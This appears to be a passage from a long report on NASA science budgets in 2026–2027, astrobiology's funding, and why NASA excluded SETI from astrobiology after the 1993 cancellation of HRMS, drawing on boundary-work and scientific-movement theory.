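*You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) describes the lobbying and votes that followed. Kiraly lobbies for the Planetary Society, which Carl Sagan helped to found. Supporters sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages, and more than 300 people took part in two days of visits to lawmakers. The House passed a spending bill by 397 to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later. The bill gave NASA science $7.25 billion, only 1 percent less than the year before.

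The Planetary Society gives its campaign much of the credit. The bill also funded several other departments, so members of Congress may have voted for it for reasons other than planetary science. But the campaigners had about eight months to reach those members, while the readers of Sagan's 1993 article had three days.

Congress also worried that the White House would not spend the money. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, had called appropriations a "ceiling, not a floor". The law therefore requires NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each of its science divisions.

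In April 2026 the White House asked for almost the same cut again:

| Stage | All NASA science | Planetary science |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026, White House request | $3.91 billion | $1.89 billion |
| Fiscal year 2026, law | $7.25 billion | $2.54 billion |
| Fiscal year 2027, White House request | $3.89 billion | $1.88 billion |
| Fiscal year 2027, House committee (May) | $6.00 billion | $2.50 billion |
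| Fiscal year 2027, Senate subcommittee (November) | $7.43 billion | |

The White House said its 2027 plan would end more than 40 science missions, but it named only a few. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counts 53 by checking which missions from the previous year's budget were missing. Some may have moved to other parts of the budget, and NASA did not answer the Planetary Society's questions about them. Without a full list, critics of the cuts have a harder time defending the missions because they must first work out which ones the plan would end.

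The House committee rejected much of the cut but still proposed 17 percent less for science than in 2026. Planetary science would lose less than 2 percent, because most of the reduction would fall on the study of Earth and the Sun. The Senate subcommittee's version, released on 12 November, would increase science funding by 2.5 percent. Marcia Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, notes that the full House had not yet passed its committee's bill and the full Senate committee had not scheduled a meeting on the subcommittee's bill.

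As of mid-November 2026, NASA had no final budget for the fiscal year that began on 1 October, and a temporary measure was keeping the government open until 11 December. The Planetary Society, in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*, thought Congress would very probably leave the decision to the new Congress that takes office in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and neither party has shown much interest in the proposed cuts. But seven members of the subcommittees that handle NASA are leaving Congress. Senator Garn, who supported HRMS, also left Congress in 1993, a few months before the vote that ended the program.

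### Astrobiology's share

Astrobiology is a group of grant programs inside NASA's planetary science division, and none of these totals shows its budget separately. If NASA still spent about $50 million a year on astrobiology, as it did in 2002, that would be 2 percent of the division's budget. Even if Congress restored the planetary budget in full, NASA could cut astrobiology in half without changing the total in the table.

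The requirement to spend "no less than" the planetary total doesn't prevent this either, because NASA can meet it by spending the money on missions. Kiraly writes that in 2025 officials used the proposed cuts to justify shrinking competitive research programs, the kind most astrobiologists depend on. In October 2026, months after Congress rejected those cuts, he wrote in *Space in the 2026 elections* that NASA science still had fewer people and less research funding than Congress intended.

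NASA has meanwhile merged its exobiology grant program with several others, including ones on how planets form and change, into a single competition called Solar System Science. Exobiology had remained a separate grant program, under that name, through the creation and closure of the NAI. Scientists who study the origin of life will now apply in the same competition as geologists who study the Moon.

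At a public meeting on 26 October 2026, someone asked NASA's head of science, Nicky Fox, whether the agency was going to cancel astrobiology. *NASA Comments On The Future Of Astrobiology* (Cowing, 2026) quotes her answer as "No, absolutely not." She said the merger would make applying simpler and encourage work across disciplines, and that the Interdisciplinary Consortia for Astrobiology Research, a program for larger teams, would soon hold a new competition.

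Cowing had been much gloomier three weeks earlier in *NASA Is Forfeiting Its Global Astrobiology Leadership* (2026), which reported that presentations by NASA officials had left a National Academies committee confused and concerned. He likes the idea of spreading astrobiology across all of NASA's science, but he expects it to lose its high profile and become "just another thing that missions do". He runs a website called Astrobiology.com, so he has an obvious interest in keeping the word prominent. His argument is still reasonable, because recipients of astrobiology funding can defend it more easily when the field has its own name and budget. But a subject without its own budget line is harder for a hostile senator to find, as exobiology was in 1993.

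Fox and Cowing could both be right, since NASA can keep paying for the research while giving the field less attention. To help settle the question, someone could count how many of the first Solar System Science awards go to work that the exobiology program would have funded.

Congress has also attached conditions to the project that astrobiologists probably want most, the return of Perseverance's samples from Mars, including the one from Cheyava Falls. The 2026 law closed the program to bring them back, though it provided $110 million for technology that a later mission could use. The Senate's proposal for 2027 supports returning the samples, but as a "proving ground for human exploration" within NASA's plans to send people to the Moon and Mars.

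## How astrobiology drew its boundary against SETI

In its 2015 astrobiology strategy, NASA said that traditional SETI "is not part of astrobiology". But the agency defines astrobiology to cover life anywhere in the universe, which seems to include a civilization on another planet. So NASA must have had some other reason for leaving SETI out.

Sociologists call drawing such lines boundary work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for scientists' attempts to create a public image of science by contrasting it with activities they call non-science. Philosophers had long tried and failed to agree on a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Gieryn pointed out that people still make the distinction every day, as when the National Science Foundation funds physicists and turns away psychics. He asked how scientists draw the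 line and what they gain from it.

He described three aims that boundary work can serve:

| Aim | What scientists do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Claim authority over a subject that another group controls | John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist, argued that science should replace religion in explaining nature |
| Monopolization, often called expulsion | Define rivals as outsiders, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur" | Anatomists in Edinburgh shut out phrenologists, who judged character from bumps on the skull |
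| Protection of autonomy | Blame outsiders for the harm that research does, so that the government leaves scientists alone | In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel attributed leaks of military technology mostly to sales and spying, and hardly at all to universities |

Gieryn also found that scientists draw the boundary of science differently depending on the occasion. Tyndall stressed useful facts when arguing against clergymen and pure theory when arguing against engineers. Most of Gieryn's examples concern the boundary between science and something else, but he expected scientists to use the same methods to draw boundaries between disciplines.

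SETI's case most closely matches expulsion. NASA ran SETI alongside exobiology for years, then treated it as a separate subject. But the agency did not call SETI pseudoscience, and its 2015 astrobiology strategy recommended "strong ties" with SETI researchers.

The motive looks more like protecting autonomy. According to Wright's 2019 paper, Senator Bryan quietly let it be known after the 1993 vote that any future SETI program would put NASA's whole budget at risk. Wright names no witness to this. If the account is true, officials had reason to keep SETI at a distance even if they thought well of it.

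The people who excluded SETI from astrobiology were mainly the NASA officials responsible for strategies and calls for proposals, rather than astrobiologists as a group. Astrobiologists' own introductory guide, *The Astrobiology Primer*, included SETI in its second edition in 2016.

### What NASA wrote, from 1998 to 2019

*Three Versions of the Third Law* (Tarter, Rummel and colleagues, 2018) collected the wording of these documents for a National Academies committee. All six authors represented SETI organizations, and Rummel had been the program scientist for HRMS. They wanted NASA to change its policy, but they quoted most of the passages, so readers can check most of their summaries against the original wording.

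NASA's roadmaps set out the field's goals. Its yearly call for proposals, known as ROSES, matters more to a researcher because it determines which subjects can get money. The last row comes from Wright's 2019 paper:

| Date | Document | SETI | What NASA wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Roadmap | Not mentioned | Covered only chemical and other biological signs of life |
| 2003 | Roadmap | Included | Asked for better ways to detect radiation or artifacts from "remote technological civilizations" |
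| 2008 | Roadmap | Included | Kept that passage and added "biosignatures of distant technologies" |
| 2008 | Yearly call | Included, loosely | Invited studies of planetary systems, including those "that may harbor intelligent life" |
| 2008 | Call for NAI teams | Included | Listed the detection of alien technology as part of astrobiology |
| 2009 | Yearly call | Not mentioned | Referred applicants to two other programs, whose descriptions left the subject out |
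| 2010–2011 | Yearly call | Included | Proposals on signals from planets with intelligent life "are also solicited" |
| 2012 | No exobiology call | | |
| 2013–2016 | Yearly call | Excluded | The same proposals "are not solicited at this time" |
| 2015 | Strategy | Excluded | "not part of astrobiology" and "well-funded by private sources" |
| 2017 | Yearly call | Mostly excluded | Kept the exclusion under one heading but allowed "nonradio" technosignatures under another |
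| Early 2019 | Amended 2018 call | Partly included | Invited technosignatures, but exobiology still excluded radio and microwave signals |

Tarter and colleagues marked the yearly call for 2008 as supporting SETI. This was slightly generous, because the call asked for planets that might have intelligent inhabitants but did not mention signals. Wright made a larger error in 2019 when he cited their paper as showing that all four roadmaps and strategies had endorsed SETI. According to their paper, the 1998 roadmap did not mention SETI and the 2015 strategy excluded it.

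The record does not show a steady exclusion of SETI after 1993. NASA included SETI in its plans for several years, and one of the teams selected for the NAI in the 2008 competition had a SETI component in its proposal. The explicit exclusion came in 2013, when someone added the word "not" to the sentence inviting such proposals.

That was twenty years after the Senate vote, and the roadmap then in force still supported SETI. Tarter and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The 2015 strategy cannot have caused it, because NASA had already been rejecting these proposals for two years when the strategy was published.

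### The ban that people still believe in

SETI faced obstacles for several years after 1993. NASA closed its other small SETI projects along with HRMS. The National Science Foundation added a ban on SETI funding to its annual guide for applicants. Bryan's amendment was aimed at a NASA project, so the foundation seems to have gone further than it had to.

Pressure from Congress led the foundation's director, Rita Colwell, to remove the ban's wording in 2000. Tarter and colleagues cite a letter about the change from her office to that of Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican whom SETI researchers credited with the 2018 House provision on technosignatures. Smith had apparently been helping them since 2000.

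At a House subcommittee hearing the following year, called "Life in the Universe", NASA associate administrator Ed Weiler said the agency was "no longer prohibited by any congressional language from considering or funding SETI research". He added that reviewers considered SETI proposals fairly. The first federal grant on Wright's list also began in 2001, which fits Weiler's account, but the list includes only nine grants over eighteen years.

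People still often say that a 1993 law prevents NASA from funding SETI. The subtitle of Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* blames "a 1993 law", but Wright, who wrote the article, says in its second paragraph that no such prohibition exists. Editors usually write subtitles, so the mistake is probably not his.

Bryan offered his amendment to the spending bill for fiscal year 1994, which the U.S. Congress passed in October 1993. Under section 504 of the act, its funds lapsed at the end of the fiscal year unless the act expressly provided otherwise, and a restriction on spending those funds had no effect after they lapsed. Congress could have renewed the ban in a later act, but Weiler's testimony implies that no ban was in force by 2001.

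The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of SETI Institute* (2019) looked for a current legal restriction on SETI research and found none. It describes a one-year ban in 1993 but cites a NASA authorization act from November 1992. The citation is puzzling, since NASA spent about $12 million on HRMS in the fiscal year that act covered. In any case, a one-year ban would have expired long before 2013.

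Some NASA officials evidently did not know that. The auditors wrote that their finding contradicted some officials' understanding of the law. Officials in the science office were also unsure whether the old legislation was why NASA had invested so little. Weiler had answered the legal question eighteen years earlier, but officials who mistakenly believe there is a ban can be discouraged about as much as if there were one.

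### Four reasons for keeping SETI out

NASA never published a full argument for excluding SETI. Wright (2018), in *SETI is Part of Astrobiology*, tried to reconstruct one to rebut it. As SETI's advocate, he may have made it weaker than an official would have, but the 2015 strategy and NASA's response to the audit provide some of the missing argument. The possible reasons are political danger, a low chance of success, private funding and different methods.

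Association with SETI was a political risk for astrobiology. Astrobiology needs money from Congress, and Congress had already withdrawn its support for SETI once. Wright answers that the giggle factor (ridicule of research that sounds silly) harms all of science and should not influence what the country studies. Tarter and colleagues similarly write that "historical politics" has no place in judging an approach's scientific value.

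Neither reply would have reassured an official who agreed about the science but feared for the budget. Better evidence against that fear is that Congress pressed in 2000 for an end to the National Science Foundation's ban, and that NASA openly invited SETI proposals in 2010 and 2011. Neither Wright nor Tarter and colleagues report any retaliation. The danger was probably real in 1994, but there was very little sign of it by 2013.

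Wright questions the view that SETI has a low chance of success. He says there is no reason to assume in advance that microbes are easier to find than technology. Intelligent life might spread from star to star, while microbes would have to begin separately in each place or be carried there on a rock. He also thinks people read too much into the failure of past searches. By one estimate, astronomers have spent less than 24 hours in total observing the location of the "Wow! signal", SETI's most famous candidate. If something there transmits once a day, they could easily have missed it.

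Tarter and colleagues use the example of a 1993 study in which Carl Sagan and others analyzed data from the Galileo spacecraft's flyby of Earth to see whether they could detect life here. Earth's radio transmissions were among the strongest evidence, and NASA later excluded that kind of evidence from astrobiology. But Galileo was close to Earth, and detecting ordinary broadcasts from a planet orbiting another star would be far harder.

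These replies show that nobody knows which search is more likely to succeed, which doesn't mean the chances are equal. An official could also prefer the search for microbes because its failures are more useful, since a mission to Mars that finds no life still returns a lot of geological data.

Wright tries to answer that objection too, by listing discoveries that began as SETI false alarms. Most of them are weak examples. Astronomers found pulsars in 1967 while studying quasars, and only briefly wondered about "little green men". The equipment that Breakthrough Listen built for the Green Bank telescope is a better example. The project's team applied machine learning to its data and found 72 new radio bursts from a source that probably lies in a distant galaxy. Astronomers outside SETI also want to know what causes these bursts.

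NASA called SETI "well-funded by private sources" in 2015. Wright replies that how much donors give has no bearing on whether a subject belongs to astrobiology. He also disputes that SETI was well funded, saying that Breakthrough Listen was spending far less than its pledge suggested, and only on a few mature methods.

The dates are even harder to reconcile with this reason. NASA began excluding SETI in 2013, two years before Breakthrough Listen's donors announced their pledge. In 2011, the Allen Telescope Array had shut down for months because nobody would pay its running costs. Private money may have helped officials justify the exclusion in 2015, but it is unlikely to be why they started it.

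Astrobiologists mostly use laboratories, spacecraft and telescopes that study planets, whereas traditional SETI uses large radio dishes on the ground. Wright counters that SETI researchers also use NASA's data. They have looked for waste heat from alien industry in infrared surveys such as WISE, and for large artificial structures in Kepler's measurements of starlight. NASA's network of antennas for communicating with distant spacecraft could also help with radio searches.

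This reason has the most truth in it, and Wright partly concedes it. His 2019 paper calls high-resolution radio astronomy "somewhat foreign" to astrobiology and asks NASA not to confine SETI to that field. But astrobiology had always combined very different methods. A chemist making amino acids in a flask and an astronomer measuring a star's wobble share no more equipment than either shares with a SETI researcher.

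### The comparison with dark matter

Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, make a more ambitious argument about SETI's chance of success. They compare SETI with the search for dark matter particles, which governments fund generously and few people mock.

Their comparison runs in steps:

1. Physicists know that something is missing from their theories, because galaxies move in ways that ordinary matter and the standard theory of gravity do not explain. SETI researchers know that intelligent life can arise, because it did on Earth.
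2. Neither group knows what it is looking for. Physicists guess how a dark matter particle might interact with ordinary matter, and SETI researchers guess how aliens might use matter and light.
3. Each group builds a detector for the effect it has guessed.
4. Either search could fail forever. The particle might not interact with ordinary matter at all, or might not exist. Aliens might be undetectable, or there might be none. In both cases, researchers would only be able to keep publishing upper limits.

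Wright and Oman-Reagan conclude that forces such as the giggle factor must contribute to the funding gap, because no basic difference in plausibility or rigor explains it. Wright added in 2018 that SETI even has an advantage, because we know that what it looks for occurs in nature.

They admit that the comparison has one flaw, which is that there is observational evidence for dark matter but none for extraterrestrial intelligence. This difference matters more than they allow. Galaxies will still need explaining if every particle search fails, so ruling out one candidate narrows the possible answers to a question that certainly has one. Nothing astronomers have seen needs aliens to explain it. For that reason alone, a funding agency could reasonably give dark matter research much more money, even if nobody ridiculed SETI.

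The comparison does count against excluding every subject whose target may not exist. Such a rule would have barred physicists from looking for the Higgs boson. In a 2005 review that Wright quotes, Chyba and Hand used this argument to defend astrobiology itself, citing black holes and the Higgs as things scientists looked for before knowing whether they existed. Astrobiologists who accept that defense of their own field can hardly reject SETI for being speculative.

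### The best answer an official could give

NASA could have defended the exclusion of SETI better in 2015 without relying on the definition of astrobiology. Its research money is limited, and its officials have to choose which subjects to fund. Telling applicants in advance that a subject won't be funded saves them weeks of work on a proposal. Ground-based radio astronomy is also mainly the responsibility of the National Science Foundation, which has been free to fund SETI since 2000.

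She could then point to the astronomers' decadal surveys, as NASA did when it objected to a draft of the 2019 audit. The auditors had cited several surveys as signs of scientific support. NASA answered that the 2001 and 2010 surveys were favorable to SETI but did not recommend that NASA fund it, and that no survey had done so since 1991. The agency added that it "was surprised" that auditors were commenting on its research priorities. The auditors revised the report and said that such choices were generally not theirs to make.

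The political risk also looks different to someone responsible for the whole field. Suppose that including SETI would add $1 million a year in useful research, and that a backlash in Congress would halve an annual astrobiology budget of $50 million. If a dollar is worth the same in either field, excluding SETI is better whenever including it would raise the chance of a backlash by more than 4 percentage points, because a 4 percent chance of losing $25 million is an expected loss of $1 million. An official who remembered 1993 could easily have put the risk higher than that.

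This case is respectable but partly circular. Wright points out that a field without grants trains few people, so few are available to write to the committees that set priorities. NASA can then cite the committees' lack of interest as a reason not to fund the field. SETI's absence from the surveys after 1991 is therefore partly a result of NASA's own decisions.

The argument about wasted effort has a similar problem, because if reviewers never see SETI proposals, nobody can know that they would always lose. Tarter and colleagues accept that an agency may turn down any proposal, and object only when it refuses to consider "clearly related" ones. An official could meet that objection by removing one sentence from the call and letting the reviewers decide.

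Wright acknowledged in 2019 that this would not have been enough to revive the field. NASA had supported astrobiologists for decades with workshops, training and special competitions, so SETI researchers would have started far behind them. Wright wanted the same help for SETI. But that is a request for priority, which an official can refuse for a much weaker reason than would be needed to exclude a subject altogether.

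### Money for the SETI Institute, though seldom for SETI

NASA was cautious about SETI but still funded the SETI Institute. In fiscal year 2018, the institute was working on 85 NASA awards worth about $81 million in total. Its scientists used Kepler data to discover two planets orbiting red giant stars, and studied how to make fuel from microalgae. It also had a NASA award to develop space science badges for the Girl Scouts.

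The auditors examined 16 of the awards closely. The institute had given up two because their lead scientists had gone to work for NASA, and the other 14 met their requirements. The auditors also checked 45 of the institute's transactions and found nothing wrong.

By contrast, officials could identify only three NASA grants from the previous 25 years for research connected with the search for alien signals, worth $1.6 million, though Wright counts four. NASA trusted the institute with public money, so doubts about its competence cannot explain why so little of that money went to SETI.

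NASA welcomed the SETI Institute's scientists as long as they proposed to study something other than SETI. The phrenologists Gieryn describes had the opposite experience, since scientists adopted a few of their ideas but kept the phrenologists themselves out of universities and learned societies.

### From 2018 to 2026

The National Academies committee published its astrobiology strategy in October 2018. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the committee called SETI a high-risk, high-reward way to look for life and discussed how telescopes and space missions could help. This was much more favorable to SETI than NASA's 2015 strategy, though cautious officials could still cite the "high-risk" label.

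In early 2019, NASA amended its 2018 call to invite technosignature proposals in two programs, exobiology and exoplanet research. The grant to Adam Frank and his colleagues, NASA's first for work on signs of technology in planets' atmospheres, became public in June 2020.

The new boundary separated radio searches from other methods, so looking for a chemical that only a factory would make now counted as exobiology, but looking for a radio message did not. Wright blames "institutional inertia" for the difference. A practical argument for separating them is that a researcher looking for pollution can use the same telescopes and models as one looking for gases from microbes. But the distinction makes little sense as a definition of astrobiology, because looking for pollution and looking for radio messages are both searches for alien technology.

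It also left some projects without an obvious place to apply. The exoplanet program covers planetary systems, which rules out searches of other galaxies and searches for alien probes near Earth. Wright called technosignatures "somewhat homeless" at NASA.

Now that NASA has merged exobiology into its Solar System Science competition, the wording of the call for proposals matters more than the old exclusion. NASA says it is still interested in technosignatures, but reviewers in a competition named after the solar system might well think a radio survey of other stars belongs elsewhere.

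## Whether framing, evidence and patrons explain the different outcomes

Astrobiology had a broad name, research that produced results without any aliens, and money spread over many universities. HRMS had a narrow purpose and very few people outside its own staff who would miss it. It is tempting to conclude that this is why Congress ended HRMS in 1993 while NASA built up astrobiology a few years later. Set out as an argument, that explanation has four premises:

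1. The two fields were alike in the respects that matter. Both looked for life beyond Earth, neither had found any, and both depended on NASA.
2. They differed in framing, workable evidence and patrons.
3. Those differences came before the outcomes.
4. No other difference would have been enough to produce the outcomes.

If all four claims are true, framing, evidence and patrons probably explain the outcomes, though the argument can't establish which mattered most or whether all three were needed.

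The fields clearly differed in framing and evidence, but their patrons were partly the same people. Goldin, Huntress and Soffen all supported SETI before they supported astrobiology. Lynn Harper, who wrote most of the plan that became astrobiology, had also managed SETI at NASA headquarters. She credited the plan's main idea, that one center should study life on every scale, to John Billingham, who had run the SETI program at Ames. Dick and Strick call him one of several parents of astrobiology. So astrobiology can't have done better mainly because it had more capable people.

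### Were the two fields alike?

Exobiology had received NASA money since 1959, so astrobiology expanded an old program. The exobiology grant program had $8.4 million in 1997, less than the $12 million that SETI's HRMS project had in fiscal year 1993. But about a hundred projects shared the exobiology money, at an average of $84,000 each, while HRMS was a single project with its own name.

The usual comparison between HRMS and astrobiology is unfair because it sets a project against a field. HRMS should be compared with a single astrobiology institution, such as the NAI, and astrobiology with SETI as a whole, which continued with private money. HRMS and the NAI both ended, while the two fields survived. A large difference still needs explaining, since the NAI lasted 21 years while HRMS observed for about one, and only astrobiology kept substantial federal funding.

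A better comparison is between HRMS and exobiology in 1993. Both were NASA programs concerned with alien life, and both faced the same Congress and the same deficit. Exobiology survived that year without the name "astrobiology", the Martian meteorite, planets around Sun-like stars or an institute, all of which came later, so none of them can have been necessary for its survival. It did already have laboratory work on the origin of life and many small grants.

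Exobiology's survival in 1993 and astrobiology's growth after 1995 are therefore separate outcomes, and they may have separate causes.

### The order of events

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule out some explanations of how astrobiology began:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 1995 | NASA officials propose that Ames drop its life and planetary sciences |
| 26–27 March 1995 | Ames managers propose keeping these sciences together, and Huntress suggests the name |
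| April 1995 | Harper and a colleague study whether NASA could create an institute |
| 19 May 1995 | Goldin gives Ames the lead in astrobiology |
| October 1995 | Astronomers announce 51 Pegasi b |
| November 1995 | Committees at Ames work on creating the institute |
| August 1996 | McKay's team announces possible fossils in the Martian meteorite |
| December 1996 | Vice President Al Gore chairs a meeting on what such discoveries would mean |
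| May 1998 | NASA chooses the institute's first 11 teams |

Dick and Strick trace astrobiology to the threat to Ames. Goldin's budget for fiscal year 1994 had cut NASA's planned spending by $15 billion over five years, and headquarters wanted its centers to stop duplicating each other's work. Bill Berry, who ran space research at Ames, drafted what amounted to a plan for shutting down. His division chiefs objected, and Harper argued that having Earth, life and space scientists in one place was a strength. Ames had been the lead center for astrobiology for more than a year when McKay's team announced its claim about the meteorite.

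Nothing in Dick and Strick's account of the 1995 meetings suggests that anybody there had the meteorite in mind, and the threat to their center already gave the managers a sufficient motive. Rumors could have reached headquarters before the public announcement, since McKay's colleagues had shown their images to William Schopf in January 1995, two months before the meeting at Ames. But Goldin recalled telling his father about the meteorite only about eight weeks before the announcement.

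The meteorite could still have enlarged the plan. Six months after the announcement, John Kerridge, who doubted the claim, said McKay's group had shown that the public wanted this research, and he predicted that getting money from Congress would now be much easier. Kerridge himself had a NASA grant, and the money did not come quickly. The first 11 teams shared about $4 million in fiscal year 1998. Harper said of Goldin that he "never came through with money, but he helped". In the early years managers pieced together small sums from other programs. Scientists also discovered new planets, found signs of an ocean on Jupiter's moon Europa and made advances in genetics in these years, so nobody can say how much of the later growth was due to the meteorite.

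The dates also weaken part of the argument that patrons explain the different outcomes. Blumberg became director a year after NASA had chosen the institute's first teams, and the institute didn't have lead teams in 11 states until 2003. Blumberg's standing as a Nobel laureate and the institute's wide constituency may have helped astrobiology to last, but they came too late to explain why NASA began it.

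For SETI, the order of events fits the explanation better. The program had few contractors and no detections well before the 1993 vote. Its 1992 name change also came before the vote but didn't save it.

### Other possible causes

Cost alone explains very little of the difference in outcomes. HRMS was supposed to cost about $100 million over ten years. In late 1997 Goldin told his advisers that he would like the astrobiology institute to reach $100 million a year. He expected "screaming from the physical scientists" but apparently no such reaction from senators. The institute never got that much, but astrobiology was soon costing several times as much per year as HRMS had.

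The federal deficit helped to end HRMS and to start astrobiology. Senator Bryan used the pressure to save money as his argument against HRMS in 1993. Two years later the same pressure threatened Ames, and its managers came up with astrobiology in response. The federal budget went from a deficit of $255 billion in 1993 to a surplus of $69 billion in fiscal year 1998. This must have made it easier to expand almost any program, but it doesn't explain why NASA expanded astrobiology and left SETI out.

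Bryan may well have been necessary to the cancellation of HRMS in 1993. The program had survived earlier attacks, and might have survived that autumn without him. But he needed the votes of many colleagues who had no quarrel with SETI. He also stayed in the Senate until January 2001, while NASA set up the NAI, and this report has no record of him attacking the institute. HRMS's own characteristics were part of what made it vulnerable to a determined opponent.

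The chance of success is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Garber, in Vakoch's collection, recounts Ernst Mayr's point that life on Earth began about 3.8 billion years ago. Humans have used radio for little more than a century, about one part in 30 million of that time. A visitor arriving at a random moment since then would almost certainly find microbes and no radio. If other planets are similar, far more of them should have microbes than transmitters, so an official could reasonably prefer to look for microbes.

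However, a radio signal can cross the galaxy, while scientists have so far been able to look for microbes directly only on nearby worlds. So the larger number of inhabited planets doesn't settle which search is more likely to succeed. There is also little sign that this comparison decided the 1993 vote, since Bryan talked about the deficit and Martians.

HRMS was unlucky to end two years before the exoplanet 51 Pegasi b was discovered. After 1995 both fields could point to new planets, which were as relevant to SETI as to astrobiology, but these discoveries were not enough to get NASA to start another SETI project.

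Dick and Strick also write that, inside NASA, any idea that could not use spaceflight was "a hard sell". Astrobiologists could attach their questions to missions to Mars and Europa, while HRMS used telescopes on the ground. This difference could count as part of framing or patronage, but it comes from NASA's purpose as an agency, and a better name for SETI would not have changed it.

The claim that no other difference would have been enough is therefore too strong. Deficit politics, a determined senator and a lack of contractors could together have ended HRMS even if its staff had framed it perfectly. The three-part explanation works best when its parts are applied to separate outcomes. Workable evidence and scattered grants probably explain why exobiology was safe in 1993. A troubled research center and a sympathetic administrator explain why astrobiology started, and the discoveries and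 a better federal budget then helped it grow. Framing seems to have mattered most when it brought in new researchers and least when it only changed a name.

### Frickel and Gross's theory

Sociologists have looked for general reasons why some new fields succeed. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, liken these fields to political movements. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, 2014).

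They offer four propositions about such movements:

| Proposition | SETI by 1993 | Astrobiology by about 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers have complaints about the main tendencies of their day | Partly: famous supporters, but little complaint about mainstream science | Weak: it began with a threat to a research center |
| It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as money, jobs and prestige | Mixed: prestige and some money, very few jobs | Strong |
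| It is more likely to succeed when it has places where members can meet possible recruits regularly | Weak: mostly NASA centers that award no doctorates | Strong: university teams, a summer academy and fellowships |
| Its success depends on framing its ideas to suit the concerns of people in the relevant fields | Mixed: expert committees approved, but no discipline adopted it | Strong: several disciplines saw their own questions in it |

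The scores fit the outcomes, but this supports the theory less than it appears to, because the scores are rough judgments made by someone who already knew the outcomes.

The proposition about complaints fits these cases worst. Cocconi and Morrison were not rebelling against astronomy, and Harper and her colleagues were trying to keep their center's science together. If the proposition were broadened to count any support from eminent scientists, SETI should have done very well, because seven Nobel laureates signed its petition.

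The proposition about resources fits this case easily, but it is close to circular. If success means secure funding, then access to funding explains little about why a field succeeded. The proposition is useful only when the resources came before the success, as exobiology's grants and laboratories did.

The two fields differ most clearly in recruitment. The summer academy at Ames took about a dozen students a year, the institute began supporting postdoctoral researchers in 2000, and the University of Washington set up a graduate program. But most of this happened after NASA had decided to fund astrobiology, so it better explains how the field lasted than why NASA funded it.

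Frickel and Gross's framing proposition leaves out Congress. It covers how a movement appeals to other thinkers, and SETI's leaders did fairly well at that. But senators ended HRMS, and most of them did not work in any of the fields involved. Their definition of a movement has the same problem, since the resistance that mattered most to SETI came from outside science.

Frickel would probably not be surprised that scientific approval was insufficient. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), he said that the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances, and that good data and a theory to explain them aren't enough. He was also modest about the practical uses of his theory of intellectual movements, which he said was still under development.

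Understanding Society makes the more basic criticism that Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that help a movement and only sketch how those conditions produce success. For example, astrobiology's many university teams should have given it political protection. To show that they did, a historian would need letters from those teams to their senators, or a staffer who remembered dropping a proposed cut because of them. The Ames case is more convincing because the steps from a threatened center to a new program are documented.

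### What two cases can show

Two cases are enough to refute a general claim. HRMS lost its federal money despite approval from expert committees, so such approval is not enough to keep a program funded. Exobiology received government funding for decades without proving that its subject exists. Astrobiology began in 1995 without a dramatic discovery, so a new program doesn't need one to start.

Comparing SETI with astrobiology is a poor way to establish what caused their different outcomes. Suppose the two fields differed in eight ways. Any one of these differences, or any combination of them, could be the cause, which gives 255 possible explanations that all fit the two outcomes. A ninth difference would raise the number to 511. More detail about the two fields can therefore make the problem worse, unless it shows how one event led to another.

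The choice of cases is also a problem. People compare SETI with astrobiology because SETI lost its funding and astrobiology gained some. A fair test would also include broad fields that failed and narrow projects that survived. Frickel told Muehlhauser that researchers can learn little about wider conditions from case studies alone, and that he wanted explicitly comparative research.

SETI and astrobiology were not independent cases either. Dick and Strick describe the 1993 vote as a constant reminder to exobiologists of how the public side of their work could hurt them. SETI appeared only in a handful of posters at the first Astrobiology Science Conference in 2000, which they see as a sign of how government funding can shape a field. Astrobiology may have looked safer partly because its planners had watched SETI lose the vote. If so, SETI's failure was one cause of astrobiology's success.

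Narrower comparisons avoid some of these problems. Comparing SETI in 1990 with SETI in 1993, or HRMS with exobiology in the same budget, holds many other differences constant.

### If HRMS had begun in 1997

If NASA had started the same ten-year, $100 million search in October 1997 instead of October 1992, and the Senate had never voted on it before, the first vote that could have threatened it would have come in 1998.

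Several things would have helped. The deficit was gone. Astronomers were finding planets around other stars, so the staff's claim that HRMS belonged to a wider study of planetary systems would have been easier to believe. *Contact*, a 1997 film based on Carl Sagan's novel with a heroine modeled on Jill Tarter, earned more than $170 million. NASA was also choosing its first astrobiology teams, so the search could have been part of a larger program.

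A five-year delay would probably also have made the equipment cheaper. Critics had suggested waiting for the price of signal processing to fall, and Barney Oliver answered, "Columbus didn't wait for jets". But radio interference was getting worse, and it isn't clear which effect of the delay would have been larger.

On the other hand, Bryan was still in the Senate and Garn had left. The search would still have had few contractors and, almost certainly, no signal. *Contact* would have given SETI new admirers, but also given its opponents new jokes. HRMS might not have reached 1997, because Ames ran half of it and in 1995 headquarters was looking for science to remove from Ames. A $12 million project that had not yet observed anything would have been an obvious candidate.

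What actually happened after 1993 seems to support the pessimists, but it is only weak evidence about what would have happened to a search that began in 1997. According to Garber, nobody has made a significant effort to restore a dedicated SETI project at NASA, even though public interest in life elsewhere grew. However, he also thinks the politics of the early 1990s had tainted SETI, and in this imagined history there would have been no 1993 vote to taint it. Reviving a canceled program is also harder than continuing one that already has staff and equipment.

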